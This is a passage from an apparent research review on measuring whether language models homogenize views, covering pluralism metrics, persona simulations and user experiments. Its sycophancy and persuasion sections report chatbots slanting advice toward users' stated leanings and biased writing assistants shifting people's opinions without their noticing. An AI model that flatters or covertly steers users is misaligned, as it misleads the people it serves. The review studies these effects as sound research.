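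An audit also needs to vary something that should affect the answer. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* included a documented bank error in some complaints and made the problem the writer's own fault in others. This difference changed the decisions 49 to 387 times as much as the largest gap linked to the writer's background. Without such a check, a small effect of who the user is might only mean that the model ignores most of its input.

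### How a fixed default can bend

A model can give anonymous users the same view almost every time and still change it for someone who reveals a preference. In the multiple-choice part of *Framing the Narrative*, nine of the ten models stayed on the same side of the scale across five repeats for more than 90% of prompts. But their answers shifted when a few words of the prompt or the user's stated politics changed.

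A model's default position and how far users can move it are also separate properties. Fu and colleagues used the system prompt to give five models political personas of their own. The personas accounted for 11–25% of the variation in the models' positions but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users shifted those positions.

A model update can change how answers depend on the user without much changing the average position. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports similar average positions on abortion for Grok 3 (5.10) and Grok 4.3 (4.72), with refusals scored at the midpoint. But when Grok 3 took a position, its answers agreed with both liberal and conservative users, whereas Grok 4.3's agreed only with conservatives.

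How uniform the answers are in practice therefore depends on how many people state their views. Suppose that the public is evenly divided on compulsory voting, and that a model answers yes 95% of the time to supporters and to anyone who hasn't stated a view, but only 35% of the time to people who say they are opposed. If nobody states a view, two randomly chosen users get different answers 9.5% of the time. If a tenth of the people on each side state theirs, the figure is 15%, and if everyone does, it is 46%.

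Asking the model only the question would give the first figure, and an audit in which every scripted user states a view would give the last. Both figures would be correct for the same model. The extra variety in the audit wouldn't expose people to more opposing views, because the model answers no mainly to users who already oppose compulsory voting.

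## What existing pluralism scores can hide

Researchers often judge how well a model reflects disagreement with a ready-made score instead of separating the variation into its parts. Some scores compare the model's answers with a population's, some count the views that one answer covers, and some measure how well the model imitates people described to it. Each score depends on only part of the variation, so a model can score well on one and still give nearly everyone the same view.

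### Distance from a population's answers

Scores for distributional pluralism compare two sets of shares. For each view on a question, pᵢ is the share of people who hold it and qᵢ is the share of the model's answers that express it. The simplest score is total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance between the model's answers and the public's is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. If the public splits evenly on compulsory voting and the model always answers yes, the distance is 0.5.

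Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both sets with their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.31 in the voting example. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.56 for the same answers. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which measure they used and the base of the logarithm.

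Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account. It is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale. If the options are one point apart,

W = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of people and of model answers at or below option k. Suppose half the public chooses 1 on a five-point scale and the other half chooses 5. A model that always answers 3 has a Wasserstein distance of 2, and so does a model that always answers 5. Total variation distance separates them, at 1 and 0.5.

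All these scores use only the overall shares for each question, so they reflect the total within-question variation but not how much of it comes from differences between users and how much from chance. If the public is evenly divided, the coin-tossing model and the model that sorts its users both get a perfect 0, as does a model that tells every user what they already think or one that tells every user the opposite.

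*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) shows how much random variation alone can improve a score. On OpinionQA, a small Llama model had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.22 from the public. Choosing one better temperature for all questions reduced this to 0.17, and choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. The prompts contained nothing about the user, so the whole improvement came from a change in repeat variation. Temperature can't change which option the model favours. Fine-tuning the model on the public's answers to other questions brought the distance to 0.13 on new questions, again without making the answers depend on the user.

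A small distance between a model's answers and a group's can hide a missing view. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, while the model's shares are 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of the group choose.

Drawing too few answers has the opposite effect and makes a good model look worse than it is. If a model matches an evenly divided public exactly, its measured total variation distance will still average 0.12 with ten answers per question and 0.04 with 100.

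As with entropy, an average over questions can hide those on which the model always gives the same answer. If the public is evenly divided on ten yes-or-no questions, a model that says yes 60% of the time on all ten has an average distance of 0.1 from the public. A model that matches the public on eight and always says yes on the other two has the same average distance.

Questions on which people mostly agree can also make a uniform model look good. If 90% of people share a view, a model that always gives it has a distance of only 0.1. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports separate results for question–country pairs in which no answer has more than 60% support, which made up 56.8% of the pairs in GlobalOpinionQA. On these pairs, simply asking a model to answer for a country put too much probability on one option. On the other pairs, the methods compared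 gave similarly concentrated predictions, so a single average would have made the difference between methods look smaller.

The score also depends on which answers researchers count. Jo tested the Llama model on questions from *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. Jo calculated the total variation distance using only answers that people had given. The model assigned almost no probability to those answers, yet the distance was only about 0.5. It could not have been higher for such a model, because the calculation left out the probability on all other answers. When Jo instead sampled 100 answers per question from the model and grouped them by meaning, the distance was about 0.74, and on roughly 30% of questions none of the model's answers matched a human one.

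*Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* proposes a way to score open-ended answers without a fixed list of views. The method estimates the range of human responses from a sample and checks which parts of that range the model's answers reach.

Even an accurate diversity score doesn't show which views a model omits. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked models from eight families for solutions to climate change, 50 times for each of 64 wordings, and sorted the proposals into 48 topics. Post-training made the proposals less diverse overall, but not every topic became rarer. In the larger models, the odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high as in smaller models without post-training. With that increase in odds, a topic that appeared in 20% of the smaller models' answers would appear in 92% of the larger models' answers. Socio-political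 approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer.

Asking four commercial models to brainstorm before answering raised the diversity score, but they still hardly ever mentioned those two topics. A reader could not tell from the score alone that the missing proposals were mostly about changing society rather than technology.

### How many people one answer represents

Scores for Overton pluralism measure breadth within an answer. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, define coverage as

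coverage = views the answer represents / all views on the question

and average it over questions to get the OvertonScore. A weighted version counts each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. On gun control, they found six views. An answer that represented only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% who held a mixed position would cover a third of the views, but its weighted coverage would be 0.66.

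For the benchmark, 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population each answered three of 60 questions. They wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used these votes to group people who shared a view. A view counted as represented if its holders gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

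| Result | OvertonScore | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Representing one view per question | 0.169 | – |
| Representing the most common view per question | – | 0.524 |
| Counting a view if any of the eight models represents it | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. The figure of 0.169 for a single view implies about six views per question, so a typical answer represented between two and three of them. But on the weighted version, only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than a hypothetical answer that represented just the most common view. Models therefore often failed to satisfy the largest group even when they represented some smaller ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may vary more, which would make an average of 4 harder to reach.

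The small groups are also a weakness. About 60 people rated the answers to each question, so a view held by 5% of them is represented by the ratings of about three people. The small groups also inflate the pooled figure of 0.687, because each group had eight chances to pass the threshold by luck.

Models that score higher on pluralism may seem less neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' OvertonScores on 15 questions with people's ratings of political slant from another study, and found a correlation of −0.41 between pluralism and perceived neutrality. They explain that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views.

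*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites this correlation as proof that pluralism is more than safe, centrist output. That distinction is sound, but the correlation can't prove it because, with seven models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50.

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between scores based on human ratings and scores based on predictions. That figure averages eight tests, each of which replaced the human ratings of one model and kept those of the other seven. When predictions replace the human ratings of all eight models, the correlation is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in the predictions but seventh in the human ratings. The predictions therefore can't yet safely replace asking people whether an answer represents them.

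Adding a view to an answer never lowers its coverage, so a long list of positions can score well even if nobody holds some of them. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also reporting validity, the share of an answer's positions that people hold. If people hold five views and an answer lists ten positions, including four of the five, its coverage is 0.8 but its validity is 0.4. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) adds that including one group's view may make another group approve of the answer less, and that longer answers are harder to read.

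Coverage can also depend on who asks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's free-text responses into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer includes. Models covered fewer claims when the user revealed a belief. A score from questions that reveal nothing about the user may therefore overstate how many views real users encounter.

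### Discussing both sides and choosing one

A model's answers can discuss many considerations and still reach the same verdict every time. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 medical dilemmas. Each offered two reasonable recommendations that favoured different values among autonomy (respect for the patient's wishes), benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. In one, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily served benefit and avoidance of harm, while the alternative served autonomy and justice. Twelve models answered each case ten times at a temperature of 1, and 25 US physicians answered each case once.

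Chandak and colleagues adapted the OvertonScore to count values:

coverage = ½ (share of the values favouring option 1 that the answer mentions + the same share for option 2)

If an answer to the psychiatric case mentioned benefit, harm and autonomy but not justice, it would score ½ (1 + ½) = 0.75. The models averaged 0.86 across all the dilemmas, so they usually mentioned most of the values on both sides. A related score, for how much of the answer discussed each value, averaged 0.61. Chandak and colleagues suggest this may be because the models gave more attention to the side they chose.

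The models' recommendations hardly varied across repeated runs. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy was zero, meaning that the model gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855 bits, equivalent to an 18–7 split. The models' recommendations also didn't vary more on cases that divided the physicians, as the average correlation between model and physician variation was −0.005.

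The physicians' figure measures disagreement between people, while the models' figure measures how much each model's answers vary when it is given the same case repeatedly. Even so, patients who see different physicians may get different recommendations, but those who describe the same case to one model will nearly always get the same recommendation.

Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the set-up had created this consistency. When the researchers stopped telling models that they had to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended one option. In a test of three models, rewording the cases reversed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the same wording. Reversing the values at stake changed 23%, so the models were responding to the content of the cases. But each case still offered only two options and left little room to postpone the decision,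 whereas real consultations often allow delay and compromise.

The models had different priorities. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model and each physician gave to the four values. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs averaged 0.100 for models and 0.114 for physicians, with no clear difference between the two groups. However, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and two others gave autonomy a weight of only 6–13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These weights depend on judgements about which option serves which value. When other physicians repeated those judgements, the top-ranked value changed for half the models, but largely the same models remained furthest from the physicians.

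A high coverage score would have revealed neither the fixed verdicts nor the low weight on autonomy.

### Large differences between groups, little variation within them

Persona-based scores measure whether a model can reproduce the opinions of people described to it. A model can score well by exaggerating the differences between groups while losing the disagreement within each group.

Suppose 65% of city dwellers and 35% of country people favour compulsory voting, and the two groups are equally large. A model imitating them says yes for 95% of the city personas and 5% of the country ones. The overall split is even in both cases, so the distance from the population is 0. The total variance is also the same:

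| | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.25 |
| Model | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.25 |

Two people from the same group disagree 45.5% of the time, but two of the model's imitations of people from that group disagree only 9.5% of the time. The model turns a modest difference between urban and rural people into a difference between two nearly unanimous groups.

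Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar pattern in 14,000 matched pairs. They described each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey to two models, using 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their life and 21 statements of personal values. The models then answered 15 of the survey's questions as that person. For each source of answers, a regression estimated R², the share of the variance that the attributes could predict. Suchecki and Florès put everything on the scale of human variance:

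explained = R² × variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers

unexplained = (1 − R²) × variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers

| Average over 15 questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

By total variation, Gemini's answers seem almost as varied as people's. But the attributes in the persona explain most of the variation in Gemini's answers and only about a fifth of the variation in the answers of the people described. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

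On some questions, the models varied more than people did. When asked whether children should learn obedience, both models produced persona-driven variance of about 1.22, more than the total variance among people. In GPT-5-mini, two-thirds of the predictable part of this variance came from a single attribute, how much the person valued following rules. On interest in politics, the models varied less than people did, answering "quite interested" 80% and 89% of the time, compared with 33% for people. A single average over questions would combine these opposite errors.

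Asking a model the same question several times doesn't restore the missing variety. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variance across repeats was 0.098, or 12% of the unexplained variance among people. Gemini ran at a temperature of 0, so little of its unexplained variance of 0.255 can be due to chance. Most of it must come from persona effects that the regression missed, which suggests that the persona determined Gemini's answers even more completely than the table implies.

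Some of the unexplained human variance is inconsistency rather than stable opinion. But Suchecki and Florès calculate that, for a typical question, inconsistency would have to account for more than three-quarters of human variance to close the gap with GPT-5-mini. The models had to imitate "a consumer" and always saw the options in the same order, which may have affected the size of the gap. Because the study used persona prompts, its results don't show how much the models' answers would vary between real users with the same attributes.

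Scoring each question separately also misses how a respondent's answers relate to one another. Synthetic respondents' answers were easier to predict from one another than real people's. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, the effective number of independent patterns in the 15 answers. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

Scoring a model on how often it predicts individuals correctly can encourage homogenization. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) prove this in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. If a share pᵢ of a group holds view i and the model gives that view with probability qᵢ, its expected accuracy is Σ pᵢqᵢ, which is highest when the model always gives the most common view. In a group split 60–40, always giving the majority view is right 60% of the time, while matching the split is right only 52%. They suggest this may explain the homogenization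 they found when GPT-4 and Llama models imitated US survey respondents on abortion and immigration. Minority opinions were too rare within the simulated groups, and accuracy for broad groups did not carry over to narrower ones.

*Demographic Pluralism* tests the effect of making a model represent disagreement within groups. For each survey question, the method divides a country's population by attributes such as age, gender and religion. A model writes several perspectives for each group, predicts how someone with each perspective would answer, and averages the predictions. With one model, using several perspectives instead of one reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.314 to 0.211 for whole countries and from 0.381 to 0.267 for the groups within them. The groups were the same in both versions, so the improvement came from adding variety within them.

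Distances were still larger for groups than for countries, which is consistent with some errors cancelling out when the groups are combined. A good country score also doesn't guarantee a faithful picture of the population. Giving every group equal weight usually produced slightly better scores than weighting groups by their estimated size. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so giving those groups too little weight reduced the overall error.

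### Figures to report beside a single score

The following figures would expose most of these problems:

- the shares of each view on every question, for the model and for people, with refusals and answers that give both sides counted separately;
- the share of questions on which at least 90% of the model's answers agree, separately for questions that divide people and questions that don't;
- the between-user and repeat parts of the variation, with the number of users and draws;
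- the distance from human answers within each group, with the number of people in that group, and the amount of disagreement inside it;
- the score that a perfect match would get with the same number of draws, and the score for always giving the most common view;
- for coverage scores, the validity of the positions listed, the length of the answers, and how often each final verdict occurs;
- the same score with and without user cues;
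- the names of the views that the model gives much more or much less often than people do.

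## Testing whether users' own views and writing converge

All the tests so far measure what models write. People can ignore or reject what they read, so only data on the people themselves can show whether they become more alike.

### What an experiment has to compare

The basic experiment randomly assigns participants to answer a question with a model or alone. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may already resemble each other, for instance in age or occupation. Researchers compare the spread of the two groups' answers, as well as the averages. The spread in the group working alone shows how much people's answers differ without AI.

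A shift in the average and a loss of spread can each occur without the other. Suppose five people rate compulsory voting from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), first without a model and then after using one.

| What happens | Ratings | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Everyone moves up by one point | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Only the two opponents move up | 4, 5, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 3.2 |
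| Only the undecided person and the milder supporter move up | 1, 3, 8, 9, 9 | 6 | 11.2 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 2 |

When the average rises from 5 to 6, the variance may stay at 8, fall to 3.2 or rise to 11.2, depending on who moves. A study that compares only averages can't distinguish these outcomes. It would also find no effect if everyone moved halfway to the middle, although that change causes the largest loss of spread in the table.

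The ends of a scale can also reduce the spread of answers. If the model pushed everyone up by two points, the person at 9 could rise only to 10, and the variance would fall from 8 to 6.56. Publishing the full distribution of answers lets readers see whether people are clustered at one end.

A narrowing in the spread of users' views is harder to detect than a shift in their average. If views are roughly normally distributed, an experiment with 500 people in each group would detect an average shift of 0.18 standard deviations about 80% of the time. For the experiment to detect a narrowing as often, the standard deviation would have to fall by about 12%. A study large enough to measure persuasion can therefore be too small to rule out a modest convergence.

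People who all read the same newspaper article might converge as much as people who use the same language model. A third group that spends the same time reading one human-written article would show how much of the convergence comes from sharing a source.

### Sycophantic advice and the gap between opposing sides

Many models shift their answers towards a user's stated opinion. If people took this agreement at face value, those who start on opposite sides should end up further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this prediction.

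In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30, all adapted from an earlier study by Enke and colleagues. The decisions included how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, and how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

After reading about a decision, participants picked which way they were leaning, such as sending the stranger little or a substantial amount. For about a third of the decisions, chosen at random, they then made their final choice without help. For the rest, they first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each chat began with an editable, ready-made message to the chatbot stating which way they were leaning. In half of the chats, the chatbot also had an instruction to help participants feel confident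 about their leaning.

To measure the slant of the advice, a judge model recorded which of 201 listed considerations the chatbot raised across the 30 decisions. The judge agreed with human raters on 79% of these labels, while the human raters agreed with each other on 73%. The table gives the gaps in units of the standard deviation of the answers people gave without AI.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
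|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's considerations that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the average choices of people leaning each way | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gap in their confidence that the best choice lay on the higher side | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, but it still narrowed the gap between the two sides' choices by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The two sides moved towards each other by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap did not differ significantly from the gap without AI, but the two sides' confidence moved further apart, an effect that measuring choices alone would have missed.

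Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers, including economists, psychologists and computer scientists, how they expected the gap to change if the chatbot was sycophantic. Of these, 82.3% predicted that it would widen, and only 10% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the one that occurred. The survey drew attention to sycophancy before the researchers made their predictions, which may have encouraged them to expect divergence.

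The researchers sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but about three-quarters were less slanted than the experiment's ordinary chatbot.

Part of the narrowing may be mechanical, however, because three of the 30 decisions offered only two options. Someone who already favours one of two options can't choose anything more extreme, so any disturbance, including confusion, tends to pull the groups together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those three choices with people's confidence in them, the narrowing fell from 0.22 to 0.14 standard deviations, which was still clearly different from zero.

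The evidence is weaker for decisions that resemble contested questions. On the eight decisions with a moral or social side, the gap narrowed by 0.07 standard deviations (standard error 0.07), compared with 0.16 on the others. This result doesn't establish convergence on those eight decisions, but it doesn't show that they differ from the others either. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's choices on subjects tied to their identity. They also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes toward four highly polarized political issues.

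### Why slanted advice can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot narrowed the gap by giving people useful information. On the seven decisions with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The gap was also narrower after conversations in which the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing considerations. The length of the chat made no difference, which counts against the idea that extra time to think narrowed the gap. These comparisons between conversations are correlational, because people influenced what the chatbot told them.

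A simple model explains how slanted information can still bring people together. Suppose the chatbot has its own estimate of the best choice, s. It reports s + β to a user who leans up and s − β to a user who leans down, where β is the slant. Users expect a slant of β̄ and subtract it. They then give the corrected advice a weight of w and their own first view a weight of 1 − w. If the original gap is Δμ, it changes by

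w × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

When users expect exactly the slant they get, β − β̄ is zero and the gap shrinks by w × Δμ, no matter how sycophantic the chatbot is. A gap of 1.03 that shrinks by 0.22 implies a weight of about 0.21. If the weight is the same, the near-zero effect of the more sycophantic chatbot implies that it slanted its advice about 0.44 standard deviations more than users expected.

The model predicts that people who underestimate the slant will converge less. The gap narrowed by 0.10 among people who used AI less than weekly and by 0.26 among the rest, which fits the prediction if people who seldom use AI are less aware of its flattery. But the researchers didn't assign how often people used AI, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

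### A smaller gap need not mean less variation

The gap is the difference between two averages, so it doesn't measure how much people differ within each side. Suppose two people who lean down both choose 3 and two who lean up both choose 7. After using a model, the first pair choose 1 and 7, and the second pair choose 3 and 9. The gap has fallen from 4 to 2, but the variance among the four people has risen from 4 to 10.

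Conlon and Schwardmann report the gap between the two sides but not the total variance of people's choices. Their figures allow a rough calculation of how much the narrower gap would contribute to that variance. When two groups are equally large, the variance between them is the square of half the gap. If the total variance without AI is set to 1, about 0.26 of it is between the two sides and the remaining 0.74 is within them. Narrowing the gap to 0.81 reduces the variance between the sides to about 0.16.

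If people on the same side still differed as much as before, the total variance would therefore fall by about 10%. A rise of about 13% in the variance within the sides would offset that loss. But the variance within the sides could also have fallen, since people who lean the same way receive similar advice, and the total variance would then fall by more than 10%. Calculating the variance of all final choices with and without the chatbot, separately for each decision, would show whether the total variance fell.

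### Writing with a model

Experiments on writing usually measure spread directly, by comparing each text with others on the same subject. Padmakumar and He found that essays written with InstructGPT were slightly more alike than essays written alone, while essays written with GPT-3 were not. In each session, a writer produced one essay with each model and one alone, in random order and on different topics, so the difference is unlikely to come from one condition having more conventional writers.

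Greater use of InstructGPT doesn't explain the effect either. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. With either model, they accepted about 70% of suggestions, and the model supplied about a third of the final text. The models differed in how varied their suggestions were.

To see whether the essays had lost variety in ideas or only in wording, Padmakumar and He had a model summarize each essay as a list of main points, then grouped similar points across all the essays. They divided the number of groups by the number of points to get the share of distinct points. This share depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, so they tried four thresholds.

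| Threshold for grouping points | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Second | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Loosest | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |

The share was 3 to 6 percentage points lower with InstructGPT than for people writing alone, at every threshold tested. But the method groups points by shared wording, so it could count one point as two if two people worded it differently. If InstructGPT's contributions only worded common points more uniformly, the share would fall even if no ideas had been lost.

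The similarity scores also look more precise than they are. The test treated each essay's score as independent, but the similarity between two essays counts towards both scores, and only 38 people wrote the 300 essays. With so few writers, the result is better evidence that a model can make essays more alike than of the usual size of that effect.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar pattern in fiction. Some of the writers in their online experiment received story ideas from a language model. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among the less creative writers. But those stories were also more similar to each other than stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each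 writer does better by using the model but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

Here too, variety within one text can hide a loss of variety between texts. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a more recent experiment, GPT-4o classified stories using nine genres. Stories that people wrote alone combined an average of 3.45 genres, compared with 4.07 when the AI did most of the creative work. Yet as the AI did more, the stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime. Someone who read many of these stories might therefore keep finding the same elements, even though each story was more varied. The same can happen with opinions if a model helps everyone cover more arguments in their essays but gives them all the same arguments.

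### What the experiments on creative work add up to

Research on this question has grown quickly. The systematic review *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) left out the diversity of ideas that people produce with AI support because its search had found too few studies. A year later, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. Because effect sizes from the same study tend to resemble each other, the meta-analysis used a three-level model, which separates differences between studies from differences within them and from sampling error.

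They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity among people who used AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen text written with AI would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen text written without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

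The effect of 0.334 is measured in standard deviations of the similarity scores, so the same difference in similarity would give a larger effect in a study whose texts all had nearly the same score. It doesn't mean that people lost a third of their variety. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.22 in the experiment on advice, which measures the distance between two groups' choices.

The result held up when de Rooij and Biskjaer varied their analysis, and they found that publication bias (the tendency for journals to prefer striking results) didn't explain it. The effect was stronger when the task restricted the meaning of people's ideas than in tests of open-ended inventiveness. This could matter for contested questions, since an essay on compulsory voting, for example, also has to stay on its subject. But the review covers creative work, where people can produce a narrower range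 of ideas without holding more similar opinions.

Their additional analyses suggest that people's ideas may stay more alike after they stop using the model. If so, that would be stronger evidence that people themselves had changed than any comparison of texts containing the model's own words. An experiment on opinions could test for this by having everyone write about a new question without AI some weeks later.

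The size of the effect may also depend on conditions that few studies have varied. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing experiments cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and groups of users. An average over these experiments doesn't show what happens when people can choose between products or ignore AI for part of a task.

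### Shifts in opinion

Experiments on opinion have mostly measured persuasion. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, a deliberately one-sided writing assistant shifted the average opinion in people's posts by about half a standard deviation. In the survey afterwards, people's own stated opinions shifted less than half as much, by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. A study that inferred beliefs from the posts would therefore have greatly overestimated the effect.

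Haste explains some of the difference. On a scale from −1 to 1, the shift in the posts was 0.38 among people who wrote quickly and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Even so, people wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help, and only 11.5% were suggestions they accepted whole.

An assistant can shift people's opinions without making them more alike. In the survey's control group, 35% of people called social media good for society, so two random people would differ on whether to give that answer 45.5% of the time. With the favourable assistant, 45% gave that answer, and the chance of differing rose to 49.5%. By this crude measure, the assistant slightly increased disagreement because it moved the split closer to even. The same shift on a question that already had 70% support would have reduced disagreement.

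Whether opinions converge also depends on how many people use the same assistant. If everyone used the favourable assistant and moved by the same amount, the spread of opinion would not change. If half the public used the favourable assistant and half the critical one, the two halves would end up about 0.41 standard deviations apart, which would raise the total variance by about 4% if the spread within each half stayed the same. Rival assistants with opposite slants can therefore increase the spread of opinion.

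To find out whether opponents moved more than supporters, researchers need to know what people thought beforehand. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask before the writing task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They asked afterward what participants had originally thought, but the assistant had influenced those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Asking for opinions on many subjects a few weeks earlier would give a more reliable baseline without revealing which subject the experiment is about.

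A larger study from the same research group, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended the test to more divisive issues. In two experiments, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Some received suggestions from an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side.

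On a five-point scale, people who saw the assistant's biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who did not. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people that the AI might make mistakes did little to reduce the shift.

This is stronger evidence of influence on beliefs than the text people kept, because reading the suggestions seems to have been enough to shift their views. But the half-point shift is again a difference between averages. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that AI can homogenize people's thoughts as well as their words. The shift is consistent with that, but it is equally consistent with everyone moving half a point and remaining as far apart as before. Its size also doesn't show what effect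 a less one-sided assistant would have.

### Records of real use

Studies outside the laboratory can show whether convergence occurs when people use AI for their own purposes. The review by de Rooij and Biskjaer includes some quasi-experiments, in which the researchers did not decide who used AI. According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, these also showed a small but significant reduction in the diversity of ideas. This result makes it less likely that the effect results from artificial tasks, but without random assignment, other differences between the groups may contribute.

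Large collections of chats offer more data but less control. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn again from what people write. They looked for signs of this loop in WildChat, a dataset of chats that users agreed to share in exchange for free access. Diversity dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower.

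The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or lead the same users to ask about different subjects. Suppose half of all conversations are about politics and half about programming, and a version that is better at programming raises programming's share to 80%. The entropy of the subjects falls from 1 bit to 0.72, although nobody's views have changed. Comparing conversations only within each subject would remove this effect, but not the effect of a change in who is asking.

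Chat records also lack people who did not use the model, for comparison. If political opinion narrowed across a whole country after an election, it would narrow in the chats too. What people type is also an uncertain guide to what they believe, because they often reuse a chatbot's words and examples when they reply. More similar answers from the chatbot can therefore produce more similar messages without any change in opinion.

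Another approach is to measure the range of information models provide. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompt variations taken from real chats. They compared the variety of claims in the answers with that in web search results. Nearly all the models produced less varied claims than a basic web search, though newer models tended to do better than older ones.

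Web search is a useful comparison because many people would otherwise have used it, but people read only some of what a search finds. Suppose a search turns up 60 claims and each person reads eight of them, while a model's answers contain 12 claims each, drawn from a total of only 30. Each user of the model then learns more claims than a person who searches, but the users as a group encounter fewer. Whether their views converge also depends on which claims they believe and how much weight they give each one, and people who know the same facts about compulsory voting can still disagree about it.

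A company could separate some of these explanations by giving a new version to randomly chosen users first. Several weeks later, it could ask both groups the same contested questions and compare the spread of their views. With 50,000 users in each group, the comparison would usually detect a fall in the standard deviation of just over 1%. It would measure the effect of the new version rather than of AI as a whole, because the other users would still have the old one. It would also miss any convergence that spreads beyond the model's users, since both groups read news, posts and messages that other people wrote with AI.

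## Testing methods meant to restore variety

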